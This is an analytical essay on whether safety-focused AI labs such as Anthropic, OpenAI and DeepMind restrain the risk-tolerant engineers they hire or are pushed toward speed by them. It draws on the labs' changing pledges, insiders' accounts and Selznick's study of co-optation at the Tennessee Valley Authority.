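# Do safety-focused AI labs restrain the risk-tolerant builders they hire, or do the builders change the lab?

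## The question, the labs and the hires

Several of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, say they exist partly to prevent harm from it. They compete for engineers with companies that make no such claim, and many of the engineers they want became known for building fast. Suppose one of these cautious labs can hire someone who, at her last company, released a powerful model before the safety tests had finished. The lab's managers must guess whether she will learn to wait for the tests, as the lab does, or keep her old habits, win a few arguments about launch dates, and speed the lab up.

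Some people think a safety-focused lab should hire risk-tolerant builders because those builders would do more damage elsewhere. Others expect that a lab will lose its caution if it hires enough of them. Still others doubt that these hires matter much because they think competitors and owners set a lab's pace. Direct evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from the labs, their rivals or people who have left the labs.

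Cautious labs hire fast builders because their leaders think they cannot shape the technology if they fall behind. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that advocacy for safety would not be enough, and that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A lab stays there by doing *capabilities research*, which makes AI systems more able, as distinct from safety research, which makes them less likely to do harm. In a 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called the distinction "extremely fuzzy", partly because aligning a language model (getting it to do what people intend) also makes it more useful.

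*Recursive self-improvement* means using AI systems to build more capable ones, with less and less human work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, concluded that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### What makes a lab safety-focused

A *safety-focused lab* is a company that builds frontier AI and says that preventing harm from it is a founding purpose. A lab can meet this definition and still behave recklessly, because the definition relies on what the company says about itself. People have applied the label to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it fits some of them better than others. 80,000 Hours judged all three "reasonably inclined towards safety" in 2023, but admitted that outsiders could hardly tell which of them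 balanced success and caution well.

Anthropic has the plainest claim to be safety-focused. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, according to several former staff interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It had a safety team before it had a product. Its legal purpose is vaguer about safety than its reputation suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Willison (2026) compared versions of that purpose and found that in 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later for humanity's "long term benefit". The second wording remains in Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both versions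 refer to safety and harm only implicitly, through the word "responsibly".

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

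An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that the company remained true to its vision of AI with safety at the centre. Two days after that article appeared, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases is costly for a company that sells access to models, though it is a narrower step than pausing development. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that capabilities may outrun its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). These warnings are weak evidence of how the company will act, and weaker than the pause, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly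 to protect themselves from lawsuits.

More than 1,000 people have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter. The signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. Some of them run their own AI companies, including a co-founder of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so not all of them are disinterested. Anthropic and its critics agree that it presents itself as a safety company but disagree about whether its conduct matches that description.

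OpenAI's founders launched it as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) announced its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need to make money, and warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". The copy of the announcement posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, that sentence now ends "as possible", without the word "safely".

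The 2018 charter went much further. In it, OpenAI committed to building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. The new principles Altman published in April, in *Our principles* (2026), contain no such promise, as Desmarais noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, so it is unclear whether the pledge still holds.

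The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings also changed. For 2022 and 2023, the company wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity", but for 2024 it wrote only of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions and quotes OpenAI's reply that the new wording serves the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, the non-profit scholar who first noticed the change, objected that it will be hard to hold the boards to a duty the mission does not mention. OpenAI still claims to care about safety in other documents. Altman's principles commit the company to preventing catastrophic harm and to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* repeats that powerful systems must stay under human control.

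DeepMind fits the definition least well. Demis Hassabis officially founded it on 15 November 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Its reputation for caution owes more to the terms its founders sought when Google bought the company. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson of a contract that would put an ethics board in control of any future AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, pressed hardest for such a board, according to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company. Today Google DeepMind, formed by a merger with the Google Brain team, says that it works to build AI "safely and responsibly", a statement about method that many companies would endorse.

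### Whose risk

"Risk-tolerant" can describe three habits that need not go together. Someone who leaves a secure job to start a company risks her own income. Someone who orders computer chips before the customers have appeared risks investors' money. Cautious labs do this on an enormous scale. Altman remarks that buying so much computing power on OpenAI's relatively small revenue looks weird, and Mills reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases. Someone who releases a model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, before anyone has checked the safeguards, puts strangers at risk without asking them. The dispute over hiring is about this third habit, so boldness with one's own career or investors' money matters only if evidence ties it to carelessness about risks to other people.

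A *risk-tolerant builder* is an engineer, researcher or founder whose record shows a readiness to build or release AI sooner, and with fewer safeguards, than the hiring lab would. An employment history alone does not show that readiness. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Ross Nordeen co-founded xAI before joining Anthropic in May 2026 to work on computing capacity, and that Andrej Karpathy, who joined the same month, had helped found OpenAI and later led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot. These facts do not show whether either man ever pushed a release past an unfinished safety test, or held one back. Evidence of that comes from recorded decisions, such as approving a launch over objections or removing a safeguard, and from the role that gave the person a say. Judgments of character are a poor substitute because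 outsiders can only guess at it.

The definition is also relative to the lab. If a lab loosens its rules, a builder who once wanted to take far more risk than they allowed may now fall within them without having changed. Anyone who measures only the gap between the builder and the lab will mistake the lab's change for a change in the builder.

### How builders come in

Most of the builders are hired individually and join a team that already has a manager and a way of working. Haranas's list includes senior people hired this way, such as Eric Boyd, who left Microsoft after 17 years to run Anthropic's infrastructure, and Tim Hughes, who finds land and power for its data centres. Neither job appears to involve deciding when a model is safe to release, but both affect how soon the lab can train the next one. Independent founders are sometimes hired this way too, including Peter Steinberger, creator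 of the AI agent OpenClaw, who joined OpenAI in 2026.

A lab can also buy a whole company. When the main aim is to employ the company's people, the deal is called an *acquihire*. Google paid $600m for DeepMind in January 2014, and Hodson's article suggests that part of the value lay in keeping its researchers away from Facebook and Apple. The deal was very different from a single hire. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating, and he obtained a separate organisation as well as the ethics agreement. Google gave the founders a reason to stay through an earn-out, a payment they would receive in full only if they remained for an agreed time. The people joining Google were the ones who asked for safeguards, so a purchase does not always bring risk tolerance into the buying company.

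In a licence deal, the buyer pays to use a company's technology and hires its founders, often with some of their researchers, while the company continues under new management. Google did this in 2024 with the chatbot maker Character.AI, whose co-founder Noam Shazeer returned to Google as part of the deal. Such deals also count as acquihires when the buyer mainly wants the people. Founders hired through a purchase or licence deal tend to have more bargaining power than a lone recruit and may bring colleagues used to working their way. Both make it easier for the founders to keep their old habits, good or bad.

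### Moderation and capture

*Moderation* means that a hire acts more cautiously at the lab than he or she would have elsewhere. *Capture* means that hires shift the lab's decisions towards their own tolerance of risk. Both can occur in the same case, since moderation concerns the person and capture concerns the organisation.

Suppose a founder who would, on his own, release a new AI agent with no outside testing joins a lab that normally tests for twelve weeks. After months of argument, the lab settles on six weeks, and he abides by that. He has moderated, but the lab has also halved its testing time.

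| Case | What an observer would see in the hire | What an observer would see in the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderation only | Accepts tests and delays he or she used to skip | Keeps its old standards |
| Capture only | Works as before | Releases sooner or tests less, and the hires' arguments or votes account for it |
| Both | Accepts more tests than before | Demands fewer than before, on account of the hires |
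| Neither | Works as before, or leaves | Keeps its old standards, or changes them for other reasons |

Capture is hard to establish because it requires showing that the hires caused the change. Anthropic shifted towards risk when it dropped its pause pledge, and it did so during a period of heavy hiring. But its executive gave competition as the reason, and that would have applied without the new staff. An observer would need more evidence than the timing to call it capture, such as minutes or testimony that new hires had argued for the change.

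A lab's culture can also change without anyone changing their mind. *Dilution* is a fall in the share of staff who hold the founding values, caused by growth alone. If a lab of 100 believers hires 900 people, half of whom share their views, the share of believers falls from 100% to 55%. *Selection* is change or stability that comes from who applies, who is chosen and who leaves. A lab that hires only builders who were already ready to slow down will seem to have moderated them. Actual moderation would come mostly through *socialisation*, in which newcomers learn and adopt an organisation's norms.

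A builder may also wait for the tests only because she has no power to skip them. That still counts as moderation, which concerns conduct rather than belief, but she may stop waiting if a promotion gives her that power. Much therefore depends on *decision rights*, the formal or practical power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release.

Whether a hire makes the world safer is a separate question. It depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the hire, and on who takes the job the hire left. If the founder with the untested agent would have found no backers outside the lab, the lab gave up six weeks of testing with no gain in safety. If he would have released the agent to millions of people, hiring him may have been worth the lost testing, unless his old company promotes a deputy who releases it anyway.

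## The argument for bringing risk-tolerant builders inside

Suppose the founder with the untested agent can either take a job at a cautious lab or accept money from investors who want the agent on sale next month. Someone who wants the lab to hire him could argue as follows.

1. He will go on building powerful AI wherever he works.
2. The cautious lab has safety tests, release reviews and worried colleagues, and his other options have fewer of these or none.
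3. Those tests, reviews and colleagues change what he releases, and when.
4. He has skills the lab needs to stay at the frontier.
5. A lab at the frontier can set norms that rivals follow and do safety research on the strongest models, and this does more good than the lab does harm by advancing AI.

The argument gives the lab two separate reasons to hire a founder who is dangerous outside it and useful inside it. The premises about his conduct (1 to 3) would justify hiring him even if the lab had no use for his skills. The premises about the lab's position (4 and 5) would justify hiring a brilliant engineer even if his work elsewhere would have been harmless.

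The two reasons can also work against each other. A start-up with a few hundred chips is limited in what it can build, while a frontier lab can give the same founder tens of thousands. The argument for hiring him therefore holds only if he would keep building elsewhere and what he built there would be at least as dangerous as what he helps the lab build with its safeguards in place.

### Who makes the argument

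No lab leader seems to have publicly made the full argument for hiring risk-tolerant builders. Its premises come mostly from people defending Anthropic or their own decision to work there, and many of these people have a stake in the answer.

Holden Karnofsky comes closest to making this argument. He advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and he defended the company in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks most AI developers don't want to slow down, and that some don't believe in the risks at all. If Anthropic left the race, he said, its rivals would celebrate, partly because they would find it easier to recruit people "who want to be on the frontier and want to win". He was talking about Anthropic's withdrawal, but if ambitious builders go wherever the frontier is, a cautious lab at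 the frontier can also draw some of them away from less cautious employers.

Karnofsky also expects that progress would slow a little if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, because fewer people would be working on capabilities, though he thinks the world would be worse off overall. By the same reasoning, a lab speeds AI up when it recruits a builder from outside the field or from a start-up that is about to fail, which weakens the argument for hiring them. The argument is much stronger when the builder would otherwise work for a well-funded rival. Karnofsky admits that he is not neutral. His wife is Anthropic's president, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that this gives him a big financial stake in the company.

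The software engineer Gavriel Cohen thought OpenAI's hiring of Peter Steinberger, the maker of OpenClaw, was probably the best outcome for everyone. His view agrees with the argument's conclusion, but only for one man and one product. A hire can also suit everyone involved without making the builder more careful.

### From founding a cautious lab to staffing one

The argument for hiring risk-tolerant builders extends an older argument for founding a cautious lab at all. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentator's essay on the company, splits Anthropic's version of that older argument into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so it is better for them to be there. The second is that their presence will make rivals compete on safety as well, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that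 the company wants to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

Amodei defended Anthropic's basic strategy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei wrote that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the strategy, which rests on the view that a company has far more power to raise its rivals' standards when its own models are among the best. He also named safety measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, such as its support for California's AI law SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations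 had left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

Calvin's list also included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better. Taken literally, the comment would justify hiring almost anyone who makes the lab faster, however careless. Amodei makes the more modest claim that being at the frontier helps a great deal, which leaves a lab free to turn down a gifted engineer it does not trust.

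The founding argument for safety-focused labs is that careful people should be in charge of dangerous work. Hiring a risk-tolerant builder adds someone less careful, so the argument for doing it must also assume that the lab will change how that person behaves. Someone can accept the founding argument and reject this one. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team accepts that strengthening a responsible lab might be good, though this cannot be true of every lab at once, but would much rather labs hired people who care about making AI go well than "status-climbing individuals who care less about the mission".

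### What a place at the frontier is worth

Karnofsky described three ways a frontier lab can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that rivals have to compete for the same reputation. It can also publish what it learns about how its models behave. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. He said that getting them to work took a lot of effort, and that making them cheap enough for other companies took more.

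Some safety methods have spread. Karnofsky pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and to constitutional AI, in which the model learns to follow written principles. He acknowledged that some people see both as commercial innovations that make AI more useful. If they are right, the spread of these methods shows only that labs copy commercially useful techniques from their rivals.

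Safety frameworks are a better test because they can cost a company sales. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have frameworks that resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but *Two Anthropics* notes that similar regulatory pressure could have produced all three. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, which argues that a race to the top also needs higher minimum standards for the companies that lag. *Two Anthropics* suggests checking whether safety practices spread between labs faster than capabilities do, and judges that the evidence up to May 2026 leans towards capabilities spreading faster. If rivals do follow Anthropic's lead, they may also follow it in dropping the pledge to pause.

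The claim about research is better supported. A safety researcher inside a lab can study models that outsiders cannot reach, has far more computing power, and has a manager whose job includes getting the results used. Even so, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that most of the promising research programmes began outside the frontier labs. For example, the non-profit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to do harm. Access to the strongest models may matter more for testing such ideas than for coming up with them.

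Critics of Anthropic reject the premise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If those researchers are right, a builder who strengthens Anthropic does harm no matter how carefully he works.

It is also unclear how much one builder contributes to a lab's position. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, said in 2024 that people and time limited AI progress more than data or computing power did, which would make strong engineers very valuable. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and few of them can individually determine whether it keeps up with OpenAI. For most hires, then, the argument depends mainly on what the builder would have done elsewhere and how the lab changes him, and little on the benefit of having a cautious lab at the frontier.

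### Whether the lab's checks would hold him

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he could hardly imagine a colleague asking to skip the Responsible Scaling Policy for one model because there was money to be made. He said this before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so his confidence is weak evidence of what the current rules would prevent.

Joseph also noted that a researcher has to try hard to draw a dangerous ability out of a model to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon, and no written policy can guarantee that effort. He thought a lab needed a culture with "everyone bought in", even under government regulation. His point is a problem for the hiring argument, which treats the lab's tests as separate from the founder. If the founder runs the tests, or manages the people who do, the tests are only as good as his willingness to find a problem. A lab could keep risk-tolerant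 hires away from safety testing, but it would also have to keep away the people who report to them.

Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude, its AI model, by roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The delay is good evidence that a cautious lab can wait, at some commercial cost, when a faster company would launch. It is much weaker evidence about how a lab affects risk-tolerant hires, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, and so needed little restraint.

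Colleagues might influence the founder where rules do not. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* advises people joining a lab to expect their views to drift towards the median of what they read and whom they talk to. This is mainly a warning to people worried about AI, because staff at a lab may be less frightened of future systems than they are. A founder who thinks safety tests waste time would instead drift towards caution. But he will drift towards the people he works with, and if he brings his old team, or the lab fills his department with others like him, their median may be close to where he started. The advice is also a rule of thumb from one researcher's conversations, so it cannot show how far anyone's views move.

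### What carries over from careful recruits

Most of the public debate about joining AI labs concerns people who already worry about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-maker to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He joined because he thought the job might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his decision did not depend on that, because he thinks a person can sometimes do good inside a harmful company.

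Carlsmith writes that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should ask what its staff would be doing instead. This consideration favours hiring builders even more than it favours hiring him, because a reckless founder who joins a lab might otherwise have run a reckless start-up, whereas a safety researcher might have done useful work outside.

Carlsmith also worried that working at Anthropic would distort his views, because people tend to absorb the beliefs around them. A cautious lab hopes that a risk-tolerant builder will absorb its beliefs in the same way. Pay may have the opposite effect. Carlsmith noted that owning shares in an AI company can make someone less willing to push for anything that hurts its sales, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. A builder who makes no such arrangements may become more cautious because of his colleagues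 but still favor early launches because of his shares.

Carlsmith's view of what an employee adds to an organisation applies only partly to risk-tolerant builders. To a first approximation, he expects a new employee to strengthen whatever direction the organisation is already taking. By that reasoning, a builder who joins a lab that does more good than harm would add to the good. But he allows that a person's own work can push the other way, and he defends safety researchers at companies he thinks harmful on those grounds. For the same reason, a careless engineer could do harm at a beneficial lab.

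Other parts of Carlsmith's case do not transfer to builders at all. He went to work on how Claude should behave, whereas a builder's job is usually to make Claude more capable. Carlsmith says he will leave if he decides that joining was a mistake, and he wants Anthropic to be ready to drop out of the race if that becomes the right choice. A risk-tolerant builder is more likely to leave because the lab is too slow, and he would take what he had learned to a faster one. Their reasons for doing the work may also differ. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will otherwise do it, and he warns against people who add that they "want to be part of the action". A lab could still be right to hire someone with that motive, provided it can control what he releases.

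### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument could hold even if some of its premises are false. Even if the founder would otherwise have given up on AI, the lab might still need his skills. Even if Anthropic has little influence on its rivals, hiring him might still keep a dangerous product off the market. But the argument fails if the lab's tests, reviews and colleagues do not change what he releases. He would then make the same careless releases with more computing power and under the name of a company that people trust to be careful.

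To test that premise, an observer would need builders with a record of early releases whom a cautious lab gave a real say over launches. The observer could compare the launches they led before and after joining. If they still released equally risky models with as little testing and as few safeguards, the premise would be false.

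## The argument that they change the lab, and the argument that hiring matters little

A founder who joins a cautious lab could release products more carefully than he did before and still make the lab less careful. People who fear capture expect this to happen once a lab has hired enough people like him. Even if he is neither reckless nor persuasive, he could change the lab because it has hired many others like him, because his launches bring him influence, because the lab needs to keep him, or because his colleagues come to believe whatever their work with him requires.

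### How hires could change a lab

The simplest way for builders to change a lab is through their numbers. Suppose the ten people on a launch committee each say how long they want to test a new model, and the committee takes the average. If all ten want twelve weeks, the model gets twelve. If four of them are replaced by newcomers who want two weeks, the average falls to eight, though nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers without strong views can also dilute a lab's caution. One hire barely shifts the average at a company of 5,000, so the effect depends on a large intake or a small committee. It also depends on decisions following the average view, which a chief executive who decides launches alone can ignore. If this effect were occurring, repeated staff surveys could show support for delaying launches falling across the company while the answers of long-serving staff stayed the same,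 and launches would then come sooner.

Builders may also gain influence out of proportion to their numbers. A launch has a date, a team and sales figures, but nobody can point to the accident that another month of testing prevented. People who ship products therefore tend to look more useful than people who ask for delays, and they get the promotions and the seats in launch meetings. Junior staff notice who gets ahead and copy them. The best evidence for this would be promotion records in which engineers who pushed launches through rose faster than equally able engineers who held launches back, with the gap widening after the builders arrived. If the gap was just as wide before, the lab already rewarded speed and the builders merely benefited.

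A lab that depends on a builder gives way to him because it fears losing him. If a founder runs the lab's most profitable product and thirty engineers would follow him to a rival, he doesn't have to threaten to leave, because his managers can see the risk themselves. They let his team skip a review, and a few months later another team asks for the same treatment. Evidence of dependence would be exceptions that the lab granted to people it could hardly replace and refused to others who asked for the same thing. But if the founder would forfeit most of his payment by leaving early, he needs the lab too, and his managers can probably refuse him.

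The last mechanism is justification, in which people come to believe what their work requires. A safety researcher who has to clear a new agent every month may decide that a month is long enough, because otherwise she would have to admit to approving products she has not properly checked. She would be sincere, so justification is hard to tell from learning. If the last five agents proved harmless, a shorter test might be reasonable. It would help if staff recorded in advance which test results would make them delay a launch. An observer could later check whether they kept to this or found reasons to discount the results. Justification can also take hold at a lab that has hired no builders, since cautious founders who need customers can talk themselves into an early launch.

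### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

The sociologist Philip Selznick described a famous case of dependence in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on his legacy, notes his interest in how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals. He called one such process co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs new people into its "leadership or policy determining structure" to head off a threat to its stability or survival (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). This removes the threat but gives the newcomers a say in what the organisation does.

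Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Powerful local interests could have made its work very difficult, so its leaders promised to work through existing local institutions. In farming, these were the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The TVA left much of its farm programme to the colleges, and its own agricultural department filled with people who shared the colleges' outlook.

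The arrangement won the TVA the local support it needed. In return, Selznick found, the agricultural group gained influence over policies well beyond farming. The TVA first planned to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, but retreated from this policy under pressure from the group. The TVA's agricultural staff also sided with the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers.

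A lab that hires a rival founder partly to stop him competing makes a similar bargain, removing a competitor but giving him a voice in its plans. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the colleges kept their own funds, staff and political allies while they worked with the TVA. A founder who joins a lab usually gives up his company, and with it most of his independent power. He keeps more of that power if he brings his team, or if the lab still depends on technology his old company controls.

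Selznick also recognised a kind of co-optation in which the organisation shares only the appearance of power. A lab might put a well-known critic on a safety panel and then never ask the panel about a launch. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) stresses this kind of co-optation, in which leaders invite others to share power, which makes them look legitimate, while trying to preserve the existing distribution of power. A lab could treat builders the same way by giving a famous founder a grand title but no say over releases. Hiring someone to remove a threat therefore does not guarantee that he will change the lab, because his influence depends on how much power the lab gives him.

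Later research supports the general worry more than it supports any prediction about AI labs. O'Toole and Meier (2004), in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, argue that individual partners in a public body's network can bias the organisation, and that most research on such networks ignores this political problem. But those partners are outside the organisation, whereas a lab employs its builders and can dismiss them. Historians also disagree about the TVA. *Power Plays*, a later study of its origins, re-examines Selznick's account and treats the political conflicts of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, as central. If those conflicts shaped the TVA more than the people it absorbed did, its history fits the argument about outside pressure better than the argument about capture.

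### The case against joining any frontier lab

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, he always says no. He gave his reasons in June 2025 in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*. Rogero works on the communications team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so his advice matches his employer's position.

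Rogero argues that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. He thinks none of them is on track to make superhuman AI safe, so helping them build it faster brings disaster closer. An engineer who promises to do only safety work would still contribute to the problem, in his view, because much of that work makes models easier to sell, and most of the rest "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models. He also expects the engineer to change, because pressure to advance AI capabilities can distort what lab employees think, do and say.

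Rogero is just as doubtful that a careful employee could steer a lab. She would have to win influence in a company already committed to speed, keep her own judgement, push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this and lost, citing the safety-minded staff who left OpenAI. He is not much persuaded by the case for staying to raise the alarm either, because labs will probably share their most sensitive plans only with senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single event alarming enough to convince outsiders.

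Rogero's advice is for people who worry about AI, but it also bears on whether a lab can moderate builders. If a lab can weaken the caution of someone who arrived frightened of superintelligence, it seems unlikely to slow down someone who arrived eager to build it. On his account, though, builders can't do much to change the lab either, because its incentives have already made it reckless. A reader who accepts his argument could therefore conclude that hiring one more builder makes little difference.

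Some people object to his advice because they share Karnofsky's view that the world would be worse off if everyone who worries about AI stayed away from the labs. Others object that a lab needs alignment researchers on its staff to turn outside research into safer products. Rogero replied to the second objection that a lab's capabilities researchers could probably use a reliable method if outsiders published one. He also said that Anthropic could not heed its own alignment researchers for long if they advised against training the next model.

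The departures from OpenAI are weaker evidence than he suggests. People who leave because they think a company is careless have evidently kept their own views. Their resignations show that they lost the argument or gave up on it, not that the company changed their minds. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he joined partly to find out whether Anthropic was the right place for him. Rogero would worry that a year at the company might change how Carlsmith judges it.

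### How cautious the founders were

The capture argument depends on the lab having been cautious to begin with. But Remmelt Ellen, a long-time organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders were "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He means that they repeatedly chose to speed AI up and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

Ellen's main evidence comes from the years before Anthropic existed, when Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large project. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write the paper on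 scaling laws, which described how language models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase. Ellen thinks publishing this work encouraged rivals to copy it.

Ellen rejects the reasons that people at OpenAI gave at the time. One was that someone else would soon have built such models anyway. He replies that Google, which had invented the underlying method, did not make it a priority until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. Another reason was that a lab in front could use its lead to make its models safe before releasing them. He thinks OpenAI had neither the secrecy nor the restraint for this to work, and it soon began selling access to GPT-3.

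Ellen also describes a pitch to investors, leaked in April 2023, in which Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Most of its current staff had not yet joined, so recent hires cannot be the source of that ambition. If Ellen is right, anyone who wrongly imagines that Anthropic began as a cautious lab will blame the builders for choices that the founders would have made without them.

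Ellen admits that his account is one-sided and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was unreliable on the company, and said they would not have stayed if Ellen's picture were true. This person has seen a good deal that Ellen has not, but is still an employee, and the reply corrects few of Ellen's claims in detail.

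Even on Ellen's account, the founders had some caution that new hires could have weakened. He reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Anthropic's decision to delay the first Claude fits this pattern. New hires could not have made founders like these much keener to build, but they could have made them more willing to release. Evidence of capture at Anthropic would therefore be more convincing if it concerned launches and safeguards rather than the size of its models.

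### Competition and money

Some people think both sides exaggerate the builders' importance. In their view, competitors and investors determine how fast a lab works, and the lab hires to keep up. A lab that fears a rival's next model will recruit more builders and shorten its tests at the same time. An outsider may then conclude that the builders caused the shorter tests, when competition from the rival caused both changes.

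Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes the case about competition in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He says competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He also says many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies want to do right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may be taking part in enormous harm if they carry on.

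Benton also says that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture argument, in which a lab speeds up because bold people have outnumbered or converted the worried ones. The people he describes are still worried, and Anthropic is still racing. His account also counts against the expectation that worried colleagues will restrain a builder, since they have not been able to slow the company down themselves. But Benton worked on safety, so the colleagues he knew best were probably more frightened than most. He does not discuss the hiring of builders or name a particular launch that competition brought forward.

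Other insiders also describe a race that no company can easily leave. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured binding rules that might slow every company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its rivals, though he thought the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. But Pachocki also wanted labs to slow down voluntarily, which implies he thinks they have some freedom to do so.

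Investors can also add pressure. In a leaked 2025 memo about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei told staff that the promise of future funding could give investors "some soft power", though he said Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for concessions. Fortune (2026) reported in another article that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public by September 2026. Public shareholders may care more about next quarter's sales than either company's first funders did. One of Anthropic's earliest investors has said that its founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in its initial strategy, which suggests they thought investors could influence how a lab behaves.

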